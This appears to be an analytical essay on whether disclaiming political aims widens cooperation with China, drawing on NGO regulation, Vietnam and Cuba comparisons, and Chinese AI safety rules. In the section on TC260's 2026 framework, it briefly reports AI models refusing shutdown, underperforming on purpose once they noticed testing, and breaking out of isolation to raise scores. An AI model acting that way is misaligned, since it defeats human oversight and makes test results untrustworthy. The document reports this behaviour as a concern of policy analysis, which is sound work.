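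The first Peace Corps volunteers arrived in June 1993, on the terms that Keeton's team had negotiated before Tiananmen. The programme's name, stated purpose and work had not changed since 1989, so they can't explain why Beijing turned the volunteers away then and admitted them in 1993. By 1993 the leadership had recovered from the shock of the protests, Deng had won his argument for opening the economy, and American officials had spent four years asking Beijing to let the volunteers in.

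The Peace Corps programme continued through the Taiwan crisis of 1995 and the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and expanded from Sichuan into Gansu and Guizhou. About 1,300 volunteers had served by the time it closed, according to the Peace Corps (2020). Washington ended it under pressure from members of Congress who objected to sending volunteers and money to a communist country. In July 2020, President Trump also ordered an end to Fulbright exchanges with mainland China and Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post reported.

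China Law & Policy's *Restoring Fulbright in the P.R.C*, which argues for the programme's return, credits Fulbright alumni with pioneering work that exposed the repression of Uighurs. A Chinese security official could argue from this that the old suspicions had been right all along. Yet Beijing let both Fulbright and the Peace Corps run for decades. Stapleton Roy, a former US ambassador who pressed for the Peace Corps early on, thinks Beijing wanted English lessons and American experts who knew China. He doubts that it still needs them enough to take the volunteers back. Someone who thinks interests decide Beijing's policy would explain the whole history this way.

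### From the colour revolutions to the foreign NGO law

For years most foreign charities and foundations in China ignored the registration rules, and officials let them. Holbig and Lang, in *China's Overseas NGO Law and the Future of International Civil Society*, cite estimates of 1,000 to 3,000 unregistered international non-governmental organizations (NGOs) and foundations working there under Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012. Chinese analysts described the unspoken rule as "no recognition, no banning, no intervention." Local governments often liked the arrangement because it brought them money. Some of these organizations funded Chinese grassroots groups or worked on labour rights, gender, and legal and governance reform.

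The colour revolutions in Georgia and Ukraine helped Chinese critics who regarded these organizations as tools of American foreign policy make their case. *Enforcing Boundaries* (Ye and Heiss 2023) describes a 2006 article in a Party-owned newspaper which warned that foreign NGOs would "undermine national security" and "propagate foreign practices." Conditions became visibly harder in the second half of that decade. But the legal scholar Mark Sidel, who worked for the Ford Foundation in China around 1989, dates the sharpest tightening on advocacy groups to 2012 and 2013, when Xi Jinping took power. He was speaking in an interview with the podcaster Kaiser Kuo, published as *Transcript* (Kuo 2025).

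Officials' attitudes could change quickly, as they did toward Nanfeiyan, a small Guangdong group founded in 2012 to protect migrant workers' rights. The local government asked it to register and then paid it for three years to run after-school care and shelters. The group also took money from foreign sponsors, including Oxfam.

In December 2014 state media announced a new law on foreign NGOs, with the police ministry in charge of the draft. Local police began to look more closely at Nanfeiyan's foreign funders, and the officials who had worked with the group backed away. Over the next year they drove it underground, and police arrested its founder for embezzlement, then released him on bail after four months. Holbig and Lang, who call the case rather dramatic, mention no change in what the group did or in what its sponsors said about it. The announcement alone had made it more dangerous for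 local officials to be associated with foreign money, and no assurance from Oxfam would have changed that.

The National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, pushed for the law after Document No. 9 accused Western NGOs of cultivating opposition. Its push displaced milder rules that some provinces had been trying out. The legislature passed the law in April 2016, and it took effect in January 2017.

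A foreign NGO now has two legal ways to work in mainland China. To open an office, it must find a sponsor to oversee its work, usually a government department or an organization with official backing, and then register with the provincial police. For a project of up to a year, it can instead find a Chinese partner, which must notify the police at least 15 days before the work starts. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that foreign NGOs may not engage in or fund political activities, and that Chinese people and organizations may not take money from a foreign group that has neither registered an office nor had a partner notify the police.

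Other parts of the Chinese government softened the law before it passed. An early draft barred foreign NGOs from accepting Chinese money and limited each one to a single office. The final law lets them accept Chinese money but not solicit donations, and it allows them to open several offices. Holbig and Lang attribute these changes to foreign pressure and to poorer provinces that wanted foreign funds and expertise.

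The sponsor rule matters most for the question of words and deeds, because a department can decline to be a sponsor. As of 2020, Holbig and Lang knew of no case in which the police had refused an organization directly. Unwanted organizations instead failed to find a sponsor. This limits foreign criticism and hides the reasons for the exclusion. A group that asks several bureaus for help and hears nothing back cannot tell whether the problem was its mission statement, its past projects or ordinary bureaucratic caution.

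### Who got an office

Morgan Lewis counted 728 registered offices of foreign NGOs in China in March 2026. Foreign NGOs opened 62 of these in 2025, the most in five years. Kuo gives a higher figure of 779 for January 2025, perhaps because it includes offices that later closed. On either count, the law did not drive out foreign organizations in general.

Ye and Heiss sorted all 593 offices that were active at the end of 2021 and found that 301, just over half, belonged to trade bodies and industry associations. Charities and humanitarian groups had 74, and the other 218 worked in education, health, the environment, science and technology, the arts, or several fields at once. None belonged to a human rights advocacy group. Business groups' share was growing, and they accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the offices registered in 2021, according to ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China's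 Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022).

Foreign NGOs had filed more than 6,600 temporary projects by January 2025, and ChinaFile found that about half of them involved education. Chinese authorities evidently accept a good deal of foreign teaching and training, but more often as short projects than as permanent offices.

Permission to open an office applies only to named provinces, so Ye and Heiss used the number of provinces as a rough measure of each group's freedom. Their statistical model also accounted for when a group registered and whether its mission was purely local. The table shows the model's estimates of how likely an otherwise typical group in each field was to have permission for just one province or for all 32 (the number of provinces in their division of the mainland).

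| Field | One province only | All provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 44–50% | 20–25% |
| Charity and humanitarian | 25–30% | 37–43% |
| Economy and trade | 23–28% | 39–46% |
| Environment | 16–21% | 50–56% |
| Science and technology | 16–21% | 50–56% |
| Industry associations | 14–18% | 54–60% |
| Arts and culture | 6–10% | 72–78% |

Ye and Heiss attribute the low figure for education to the Party's old worry that foreigners will spread Western ideas through schools and universities. That is plausible, but arts groups also spread ideas, and they have the widest reach, perhaps partly because the category includes bodies such as the World Dance Council and the Special Olympics. Science and technology groups have fairly wide reach, level with environmental groups. All these organizations had already passed the screening, so the model can't show how the authorities treated those that never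 got an office.

Estimates of the number of foreign NGOs in China before the law are too rough to show what share left. Estimates for just before the law run above 7,000, far more than earlier ones for the Hu years. By September 2020, only 460 had an office and 1,008 had filed at least one temporary project. ChinaFile's *What Future for International NGOs in China?* reported in 2021 that the law had hardly affected trade associations, while groups working on rights could spend months on paperwork and never get approval. Some of these groups had quietly left, and others were still negotiating one project at a time.

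Foreign organizations had to register even if they had no political aims. In 2021 police visited a number of unregistered organizations, many of them foundations, trade associations and membership bodies, and urged them to open offices if they wanted to stay, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *China Crackdown on Non-Registered NGOs* (2021). But some local governments now compete for foreign organizations whose work they value. Since January 2026 the authorities in Lin-gang, a development zone in Shanghai, have been able to sponsor economic and technology groups themselves, and they help groups in other fields find a sponsor elsewhere. A foreign AI safety organization would therefore have a clear reason to call itself a technology group. According to Morgan Lewis, the Lin-gang authorities also refund half the cost of some events, up to 2 million yuan, and help with access to the international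 internet.

### Changing the work and changing the description

Most groups that adapted to stay in China changed their work as well as how they described it. Oxfam got its office in 2017 after its prospective sponsor made it stop working with other organizations and local agencies. The Ford Foundation, one of the targets of *Silent Contest*, registered under the sponsorship of the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries. The foundation also funds the World Philanthropy Forum, an annual event the association helped start. Holbig and Lang report that foreign and Chinese speakers there praise the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

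Before the law, foreign NGOs often justified working in China by their contribution to women's rights, children's rights or the climate. The heads of state-backed Chinese NGOs now tell them they should join official networks and help with "people-to-people connectivity," the Belt and Road's term for cultural and social exchange. Many service charities have complied, but they have also stopped supporting Chinese groups that campaign for workers or gay people or that help citizens with complaints against the state. Their survival therefore doesn't show whether describing their work in the new terms would have been enough by itself.

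Ye and Heiss cite research by Lian and Murdie that found something similar across many countries. Where governments tightened the rules, foreign NGOs ran more cooperative programmes, praised official policy and worked more with the state. Nearly 100 countries have proposed or passed restrictions on NGOs in the past two decades. Few of these countries have a doctrine of peaceful evolution, so much of what Beijing did after 2017 may not need an explanation specific to China.

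The best comparison within a single field is between two environmental organizations. The Nature Conservancy opened a Beijing office in 1998, and Greenpeace began working in China in 2001. The Nature Conservancy registered in May 2017 with the national forestry administration as its sponsor, and has permission to work in 27 provinces. Greenpeace has no registered office and relies on temporary projects, of which Ye and Heiss counted 67.

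A later draft of *Enforcing Boundaries* points out that the two organizations also describe themselves very differently. The Nature Conservancy calls its approach "non-confrontational" and "collaborative," while Greenpeace talks about "non-violent direct action" and work that "brings change." It is hard to tell whether this wording matters, because their work differs too. Greenpeace uses protests to shame governments and companies, and The Nature Conservancy does not, so a forestry official had a practical reason to prefer The Nature Conservancy. Even so, Greenpeace is far from being expelled, as Chinese partners still file its projects with the police, who accept more than ten a year.

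The closest example of a reaction to words alone comes from Holbig and Lang's interviews. The leaders of two foreign NGOs said that police had asked their Chinese offices about English-language publications that their headquarters or sister groups had put out in other countries. The police thought these publications were critical of China's behaviour in the developing world. The Chinese offices had apparently done nothing new, and the staff questioned may never have met the people who wrote the publications. Both leaders worried about the safety of their Chinese employees.

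An AI company that published its hope for an end to one-party rule might put its Chinese partners in the same position. But the police in these cases were concerned with criticism of China's conduct abroad, not a wish to liberalize China, and neither leader is reported to have lost an office over it. Other people in the field told Holbig and Lang that a group with staff in China now has to be more careful about what it says anywhere in the world. That caution makes the effect of statements harder to measure, because the organizations with the most to lose will have stopped making them.

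### The American embassy's events

In June 2024 Nicholas Burns, then the US ambassador, complained to the *Wall Street Journal* that Beijing was making exchanges between ordinary Chinese and Americans "impossible." He said that officials had interfered with 61 of the embassy's public events since November 2023, when Xi and President Biden met and agreed to encourage such contact (Han, *Beijing making US-China exchanges 'impossible'*). Officials had pressed people not to attend and questioned some of those who did, sometimes at home and late at night.

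Few of the events were about politics. Asia Business Daily lists talks by mental health experts, a panel on women entrepreneurs, documentary screenings and cultural performances. The embassy also said that about half the people it had chosen for American-funded exchanges over two years had pulled out, and it blamed pressure from authorities, schools and employers. NBC New York reported that university fairs had withdrawn invitations to American diplomats, citing ideological or national security reasons.

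Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, replied that Burns's remarks "do not reflect the facts." Newsday (2024) reported that the ministry also accused the United States of disrupting exchanges. Washington had closed both the Peace Corps and Fulbright programmes in China four years earlier, so the complaint is fair, but it doesn't answer the charge that police had questioned people for going to a talk.

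The figures all come from the embassy, which had an interest in the dispute. If they are roughly right, who hosted an event mattered more than its subject. Burns called the interference routine and said it affected "nearly every public event," so leaving politics off the programme gave an event very little protection. But these events were public, and a closed, ministry-approved meeting of engineers might be treated differently. It would help to know how the police treated a similar mental health talk at the embassy of a small neutral country.

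## Whether disclaiming political aims widens cooperation

The United States has promised in writing to leave Vietnam's political system alone, and has made a looser promise to China. Vietnam's ruling party, like China's, fears "peaceful evolution". Congress, by contrast, committed the United States to seeking political change in Cuba. If disclaimers work, Vietnam should have become more open to cooperation after the US promise, and Cuba less open after Congress's commitment.

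### Vietnam's written pledge

The Communist Party of Vietnam warns its members about peaceful evolution (*diễn biến hòa bình*) much as the Chinese party does. On 25 July 2013 President Barack Obama received Vietnam's president, Truong Tan Sang, and the two announced a "comprehensive partnership." The White House's *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Truong Tan Sang* (2013) includes among the partnership's principles respect for "each other's political systems, independence, sovereignty, and territorial integrity."

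The partnership covered nine fields, including human rights. Sang said Vietnam was ready to sign the UN Convention Against Torture by the end of the year and would invite a UN expert on religious freedom to visit. Vietnam agreed to these broad talks in the same text in which the United States promised to respect Vietnam's political system.

Two years later Obama received Nguyen Phu Trong, the first general secretary of the Vietnamese party to visit the United States. Trong held no state office, so the invitation showed that Washington was willing to deal with the Party itself. The White House's *United States – Vietnam Joint Vision Statement* (2015) repeated the pledge and listed what had happened since 2013. Trade had grown quickly, a civil nuclear agreement had taken effect, Washington had eased its restrictions on arms sales, and Vietnam had ratified the torture convention. Bodies linked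 to the Vietnamese party had held their first exchanges with institutes linked to the Republicans and Democrats. Hanoi also licensed Fulbright University Vietnam, a new university with American ties.

The growth continued under presidents of both parties. CSIS's *An Indispensable Upgrade* mentions an energy partnership in 2019 and the first visit by an American vice president in 2021. In September 2023 Trong and President Biden raised relations to Vietnam's highest diplomatic rank, which Russia and China also hold.

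The timing is consistent with the pledge having helped, but Vietnam might have upgraded relations with the United States without it. Relations had been improving since the two countries established them in 1995, and they had signed a defence memorandum in 2011, before any comprehensive partnership. Vietnam also had other reasons to want American friendship. It and China have rival claims in the South China Sea, which both joint statements discuss, and the United States is its largest export market.

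The United States also continued to express hope for change in Vietnam. Swanton and Altman-Lupu (2024), in *Vietnam's Leaders Declare War on Human Rights*, complain that it and the European Union have argued for years that closer ties would promote human rights there. Hanoi therefore heard both the disclaimer and the hope, and expanded ties anyway. This fits the view that interests determine cooperation at least as well as it fits the view that disclaimers help.

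### What Vietnam's leaders told their own officials

On 13 July 2023, two months before Biden's visit, the Vietnamese Politburo issued Directive 24, a secret order on protecting national security during "comprehensive and deep international integration." Swanton and Altman-Lupu analysed a leaked copy for Project88, which monitors human rights in Vietnam. The Politburo warned that "hostile and reactionary forces" had used international cooperation to influence legislation and to form independent unions and opposition groups. It feared that people would use Vietnam's international commitments to promote "color revolutions." It ordered officials to "closely manage" citizens who went abroad, even as tourists, and to refuse foreign money for legislative projects with "complex and sensitive content."

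The text is probably genuine. Project88 could not independently verify its copy when it published the analysis, but NPR (2024) checked the contents against a copy from another source. At least 45 state media reports mention the directive by name and date, and 23 of them quote it. Vietnam's Foreign Ministry told NPR only that the country had issued "various documents" to strengthen its national security.

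Swanton and Altman-Lupu read the directive as treating all foreign commerce and cooperation as a threat. But in the orders they quote, the Politburo wanted most foreign aid and investment to go ahead under closer inspection, and banned outright only a few things, such as independent political organizations. Still, this fear led Vietnam to restrict foreign aid, and the restrictions since 2016 have reportedly held up billions of dollars in grants and loans.

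It also affected what Vietnam's broad agreements meant in practice. The government was willing to discuss rights with foreign governments but arrested Vietnamese who tried to take part. In 2015 Hanoi had said it would make any reforms a planned Pacific trade agreement required, including on workers' rights. In Directive 24 the Politburo told officials to take part in the international convention on freedom of association while "ensuring the ongoing leadership of the Party." In 2021 a group of Vietnamese NGOs tried to set up a network to monitor the country's trade agreement with the European Union. The authorities soon arrested two of its board members on tax evasion charges that Project88 calls false, and filled the network with organizations friendlier to the government.

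A newer leak suggests that the suspicion outlasted the 2023 upgrade. In August 2024 planners at the Ministry of Defence finished "The 2nd U.S. Invasion Plan," which Project88 made public in February 2026. According to Global News' *Vietnam prepared for possible U.S. 'war of aggression,' military doc shows*, the planners saw little current risk of war and called the United States "a partner and an important link." They also thought it wanted to "spread and impose its values" to gradually change Vietnam's socialist government. The Diplomat's *Vietnam Planning For 'Second US Invasion,' Leaked Government Document Claims* takes the plan as a sign that Hanoi deeply distrusts American declarations of respect for its system, which Washington had been making for eleven years when the plan was finished.

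Other parts of the government may have been easier to persuade. Ben Swanton of Project88 sees a consensus across ministries, but Nguyen Khac Giang, a researcher at a Singapore institute, told the same outlet that the military had never been comfortable with the closer partnership. In June 2024 army television accused Fulbright University of fomenting a colour revolution, and the Foreign Ministry defended the university. Obama and Sang had welcomed the plan for it in 2013. A written pledge of respect might be most useful in a dispute like that, because diplomats could show it to the army, though nobody outside the government knows whether they did.

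The leak did not end the relationship either. In August 2026, six months after the plan came out, *Việt Nam considers United States one of leading strategic partners* (Việt Nam News, 2026) reported that To Lam, by then both general secretary and president, had again called the United States one of Vietnam's top strategic partners.

### Cuba and the law of 1992

The U.S. Congress wrote its political aim for Cuba into law with the *Cuban Democracy Act*, which took effect in October 1992, just after Cuba had lost its Soviet support. The act committed the United States to "seek a peaceful transition to democracy" through sanctions on Fidel Castro's government and "support for the Cuban people." As part of that support, Congress permitted telephone services, ordered the Postal Service to provide direct mail service, and allowed the government to fund "nonviolent democratic change in Cuba" through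 NGOs.

Functionalists like Mitrany expected governments to manage routine business such as mail together, whatever they thought of each other. Congress, however, put mail service with Cuba in the same section of law as aid to Castro's opponents, the kind of link Chinese theorists of peaceful evolution warn about.

Edward Gonzalez, a RAND analyst, examined the results for the Pentagon in *Cuba, Clearing Perilous Waters?* (1996). He writes that the contact provisions, known as "Track II" (unrelated to the unofficial expert talks of the same name), were bringing more academic exchanges and support for Cuban NGOs. He also thought that in its first years the law strengthened Castro and the hardliners, who could rally nationalists against it, and forced reformers to line up behind them. The reformers were mainly young economists and technocrats, many of them at government-supported research centres,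 and were the natural partners for visiting American academics.

In March 1996 Raúl Castro, then the defence minister, told the Central Committee that some of these researchers, scholars at the Party's own Centre for the Study of the Americas, had been drawn into serving American aims. The Party replaced the centre's director and later dispersed its researchers to other institutions. A month before the speech, police had arrested members of Concilio Cubano, an alliance of more than 100 dissident groups that wanted to hold a public meeting. *Human Rights Violations in Castro's Cuba* (1996), the record of a June hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, reprints an Amnesty International report on that crackdown.

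People who want American sponsors to keep quiet about liberalization could cite this case. A foreign government announced that contact was meant to change the system, and the local scholars involved suffered as a result.

But the 1992 law also tightened the embargo, for instance by barring ships from handling freight in American ports for 180 days after trading in Cuba. In February 1996 Cuban fighters shot down two small planes flown by an exile group, and within weeks Washington had adopted the much harsher Helms-Burton law. Gonzalez thought Helms-Burton had pushed reformers closer to the Castro brothers even before it passed. Under that much pressure, Havana might have purged its think tanks even if Congress had said nothing about democracy.

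Castro's government also kept making narrow agreements it considered useful with the United States, even though declared US policy was to see it replaced. In May 1995 the two countries reached an immigration deal, which Gonzalez credits with helping to calm the island. Castro's top foreign policy goal was to get the embargo lifted, so he wanted more business with the United States.

Gonzalez's advice to the Pentagon shows why a Cuban official might distrust softer American language. He wanted Washington to pledge non-aggression, invite Cuban officers to observe military exercises, and lift its ban on contact between the two countries' military attachés abroad. These steps were meant to encourage "system change from above and below," on the model of Leipzig in 1989, where protests helped bring down East Germany's communist government. Even the promised respect for sovereignty was for "a post-Castro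 Cuba." *Silent Contest* accused Americans of using military exchanges to promote this kind of change.

The United States disclaimed political aims in Vietnam and declared them in Cuba, and cooperation went much further with Vietnam. But it was also trading with Vietnam while putting economic pressure on Cuba, and its statements followed from those policies. Comparing the two countries therefore cannot show what effect the statements had by themselves.

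### Assurances to Beijing

China has received a less formal assurance than Vietnam. According to the Chinese government's accounts, Biden told Xi in a video call in November 2021, and again in Bali a year later, that the United States did not seek to change China's system. The White House's accounts left this out, but American officials said much the same on other occasions. In a May 2022 speech on China policy, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said, "We do not seek to transform China's political system." In the same speech, he criticized repression in Xinjiang and Tibet and said that Washington would "shape the strategic environment around Beijing."

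Hanoi could point to a text that both governments had issued. Beijing had mostly its own record of what Biden had told Xi. It doubted Biden's promise but publicized that record often. Once a private assurance is public, Beijing can openly accuse Washington of breaking it. In the Chinese account of the Bali meeting, Xi said that he took Biden's commitments seriously, then told the United States to stop saying one thing and doing another. At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, he listed China's political system among four red lines that Washington must not challenge.

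Contact did not become noticeably easier in the meantime. The American embassy complained of interference with its events in the months after November 2023, when Biden, by Beijing's account, repeated the assurance. Chinese police apparently either had not heard about the assurance or did not think it affected their work.

The Trump administration went further in 2025. It closed USAID, cut back the overseas broadcasters, and published a National Security Strategy in December that promised good relations with other countries "without imposing on them democratic or other social change" at odds with their traditions. No American president had come closer to saying what the Party wanted to hear. Closing whole agencies also required a sacrifice, which made the words more believable than Biden's.

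Some Chinese commentators were delighted. *Global Times* compared Voice of America, the best known of the broadcasters, to a dirty rag that its own government had thrown away. But official warnings continued. The May 2025 white paper and Xinhua's report on "colonization of the mind" both came out after the cuts began, and Chen Yixin's article appeared four months after the strategy.

Chen runs a ministry that exists to fight subversion, so he was unlikely to say the threat had ended. He also had some reason to doubt that it had, because in the same strategy the administration proposed "cultivating resistance" within European countries to their governments' current course. A Chinese reader could conclude that Washington still wanted to influence politics in other countries and had found new targets.

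A change could also show up outside public warnings. The rise in new foreign NGO offices in 2025 might mean that the police had relaxed a little, but local governments that wanted foreign money and expertise had their own reasons to welcome the offices.

### The sequence in 2026

Talks on AI resumed in 2026, a few months after the strategy appeared. In November the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said in a speech that the United States would discuss AI with China at the coming summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He hoped for a channel for reporting risks and an exchange of standards for testing models.

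Disclaiming political aims might explain this, but so might any of several other developments from about the same time. According to the same report, the two presidents had visited each other's countries within half a year, and their governments had created joint councils on trade and investment and settled a framework for matching tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. AI systems had also become far more capable in the meantime, which gave both governments more to worry about.

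Both of Bessent's topics are also narrow. If the strategy helped, it helped restart talks rather than widen them. Better evidence would be a Chinese official arguing internally that Washington's change of policy had made some wider topic safe to discuss.

At the same event, Ambassador Xie Feng described the relationship the two presidents had agreed to build as one of "respect, fairness and reciprocity." In Chinese diplomacy, "respect" usually includes leaving the other side's political system alone. Beijing evidently likes the assurance, even if its security officials would not rely on it.

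### Who can keep the promise

A president can make only limited promises on behalf of the United States. For example, the 1992 law let the president waive its main trade restrictions only after reporting that Cuba had held free elections and met several other conditions, including progress toward a free market. A later president who wanted to reassure Havana would have had to persuade Congress first. Chinese officials know that Congress can also pass laws about China, and that a national security strategy rarely outlasts the president who issued it.

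A disclaimer by the US government does not bind private Americans. The Hudson Institute published *China after Communism* in July 2025, after USAID had closed. An AI company can speak only for itself, and even that is hard. Anthropic has offered a mild assurance, but Amodei has expressed support for Chinese dissidents. That support is enough to justify caution from a security official in Beijing, whichever position is the company's real policy.

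Promises about present aims also don't address fears about how the United States would respond to a future uprising. Zachary Abuza, who studies the Vietnamese military, told Global News that even some of Vietnam's more progressive leaders see the Americans as good partners for now but think the United States would support a colour revolution if one broke out. An American official could sincerely disclaim any wish to start a revolution and still be unable to say what Washington would do if one began. Chinese leaders have little reason to expect neutrality, because Americans sheltered dissidents and imposed sanctions in 1989.

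A government that stops promoting democracy abroad may still remove foreign governments. Early in 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Abuza expected the Vietnamese to find this confusing, since the same administration had played down human rights. For a party leader who mainly wants to stay in power, being removed is a greater danger than democracy promotion, and an assurance that covers only democracy doesn't address it.

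Closing USAID damaged Vietnamese trust in the United States, even though communist security services had long suspected the agency. The closure disrupted work to clean up dioxin left by American defoliants and to clear unexploded American bombs. Hanoi valued that work, and both joint statements described it as a way to overcome the past.

Promises about a single project are easier to keep and to check. An American institute that wants to compare tests for AI biological-weapons risks with a Chinese institute can agree in writing on who attends, what the two will publish and which subjects they will avoid, even though it cannot speak for Congress or the next president. Its Chinese partners can then see whether it keeps the agreement.

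## Why Beijing treats the values of AI models as a security matter

Politics is harder to keep out of a project when the product answers political questions. The foreign factories in Shenzhen may have changed what their workers wanted from the government, but the goods they made had no political content. A language model will usually produce an opinion on Taiwan if asked, and that opinion depends on the text the model learned from and on which replies its developers rewarded during training. In the 1990s, people who feared peaceful evolution had to argue that commerce would eventually change minds, whereas a student can now get a foreign account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests from a chatbot in one evening.

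Censors can watch a film before its release, but a chatbot generates a new answer each time, so regulators can only control what goes into the model, test a sample of what comes out, and hold the provider responsible for the rest.

China's rules on the values of AI models affect safety talks because they make a model's politics part of what Chinese officials mean by AI safety. This is true even though the rules govern what the Chinese public reads and the talks would not make American chatbots available in China. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security," and regulators use it for a model that leaks data, one that insults a national hero and one that resists being switched off.

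### The 2023 measures and the 2025 test

In April 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI. *China's New AI Regulations* (Zhang, 2023) quotes the draft's requirement that AI-generated content "shall embody the Core Socialist Values," the Party's official list of national virtues. The final measures that July kept this requirement. Article 4 also forbids inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, as translated in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

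The final version was milder in other ways. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reports that the regulator dropped a threatened fine of up to 100,000 yuan and asked companies for effective precautions instead of perfect results. According to the translation on ETO AGORA, the measures also exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Two institutes comparing how an unreleased model handles questions about pathogens would therefore be exempt, whatever the model says about the Party.

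Two government standards agencies turned the demand into numerical requirements in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect that November. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it. The standard mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people.

The drafters list 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of core socialist values, nine as discrimination, five as commercial misconduct and seven as harm to individual rights. The other two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The first of the eight is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Others are harming the national image and encouraging separatism, but the eight also include terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which many governments restrict. Biological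 weapons and loss of human control are not on the list.

An assessor checks a company's data and model against minimum samples and pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions that invite a risky reply | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
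| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The questions that a general-purpose model should answer include some on China's system, history, national image and "heroic martyrs," so a company can't pass by training its model to avoid every sensitive subject. It has to bring the model's answers to them closer to "mainstream perception."

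Companies must also reject a data source if more than 5 per cent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy." If they need foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, they must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though no ratio is specified.

Much of this is ordinary Chinese censorship applied to a new medium. The standard shows that safety testing in China routinely covers political content, and that the engineers who do the testing work for companies and universities that foreigners may want to meet. It doesn't show that officials blame foreigners for a bad answer, since a model built in Hangzhou can offend by repeating something from its training data. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

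### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, the committee that proposed the standard, also publishes a broader guide to AI risks and updates it every September. The first edition was the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). According to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), its list of risks included the use of AI "in launching cognitive warfare," meaning attempts to manipulate how people think, and the possibility that AI might become uncontrollable.

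In a 2025 China Daily interview about the second edition, a researcher called "cognitive confrontation" and "harmful content" familiar safety topics. In that edition, TC260 also warned that AI was upending conventional views on employment, childbirth and education, and so challenging "the traditional social order." *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

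Loss of control is prominent in the latest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface, TC260 observes that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks and shows signs of improving itself. One passage describes models that refused to shut down, deliberately did worse on tests once they noticed the testing, or broke out of isolation into real outside systems to raise their scores. Western safety researchers worry about the same behaviour, which does not depend on a model's views on the Party.

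Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, told CCTV News' *News 1+1* (2026) that the new focus is on agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, because their online actions can now cause harm in the physical world. The guide isn't binding, but Wen expects regulators to use it as a standard. The shift from what models say to what they do should help the talks, since it adds dangers that officials can discuss without getting into politics.

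TC260's guide still addresses values, warning that false or biased training data can disturb a model's "value alignment" and even lead it to produce illegal information. In China, illegal information includes incitement against the socialist system, so a model that is well aligned in this sense is also politically obedient. TC260 criticizes closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, because only the maker sets the safety rules and outsiders can hardly audit them. It names no country, but the best-known closed models are American. It also counts export controls by "individual countries" as a safety risk, though Washington considers them part of its own security policy.

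### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's principles for governing AI internationally, at a Belt and Road forum in October 2023. China then circulated it at the UN (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The initiative opens by calling AI governance "a common task faced by all countries." TC260 presents its own guide as a way of carrying out the initiative.

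One clause resembles the old warning about peaceful evolution. In the English text from China's Ministry of Commerce, Beijing opposes using AI for manipulating public opinion or "intervening in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order," and says countries that supply AI abroad should respect their customers' sovereignty and laws. The Foreign Ministry's slightly sharper Chinese text condemns exploiting an *advantage* in AI for such purposes and adds that suppliers should accept the legal jurisdiction of the countries they serve. A year later, Amodei imagined democracies offering AI services that autocracies could not block, which is almost exactly what this clause opposes.

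Another clause of the Global AI Governance Initiative opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to keep other countries from developing AI. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) also quotes its call for equal rights to develop AI whatever a country's "social system." These passages are mainly about access to technology. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* interprets the initiative as an effort to protect both this access and China's sovereignty. The two aims are consistent, because Beijing wants ideology kept out of decisions about who may buy chips and wants each government to decide what its own chatbots may say.

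The initiative also says that AI should conform to the "common values of humanity," which it lists as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. The Party condemned "universal values" in Document No. 9, and it does not think that democracy requires competing parties. An American delegate who didn't know this could easily mistake the list for common ground.

The sovereignty clauses are weaker evidence of fear than the domestic rules. Chinese diplomats use such language on many subjects, and governments that import AI have their own reasons to like it. Beijing's later proposals seem to stress what China can offer. In July 2026 it published an action plan for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai, where governments also signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to a Chinese industry bulletin, the plan's eight headings cover data, computing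 power, open-source software, applications, training, common rules, safety and "AI for good." None mentions interference or social systems, though a clause on either could easily fit under rules or safety.

### Chinese scholars on AI and political security

Some Chinese academics describe AI itself as a political danger. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, of the China University of Mining and Technology, argue that it could distance some users from mainstream ideology and weaken people's identification with the political system. They partly blame the algorithms that choose what people see, and want human gatekeepers to supervise those algorithms. They also think the state can use AI to strengthen political security.

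That is close to the old fear, but the paper's abstract does not mention peaceful evolution or accuse foreign chatbots of spreading it. Zhang is an associate professor, not a senior official. China's national social science fund helped fund the paper, which suggests that the state considers the subject worth studying, but one paper cannot show how common the view is. TC260's use of the term "cognitive warfare" is better evidence, because that body works under the internet regulator's guidance.

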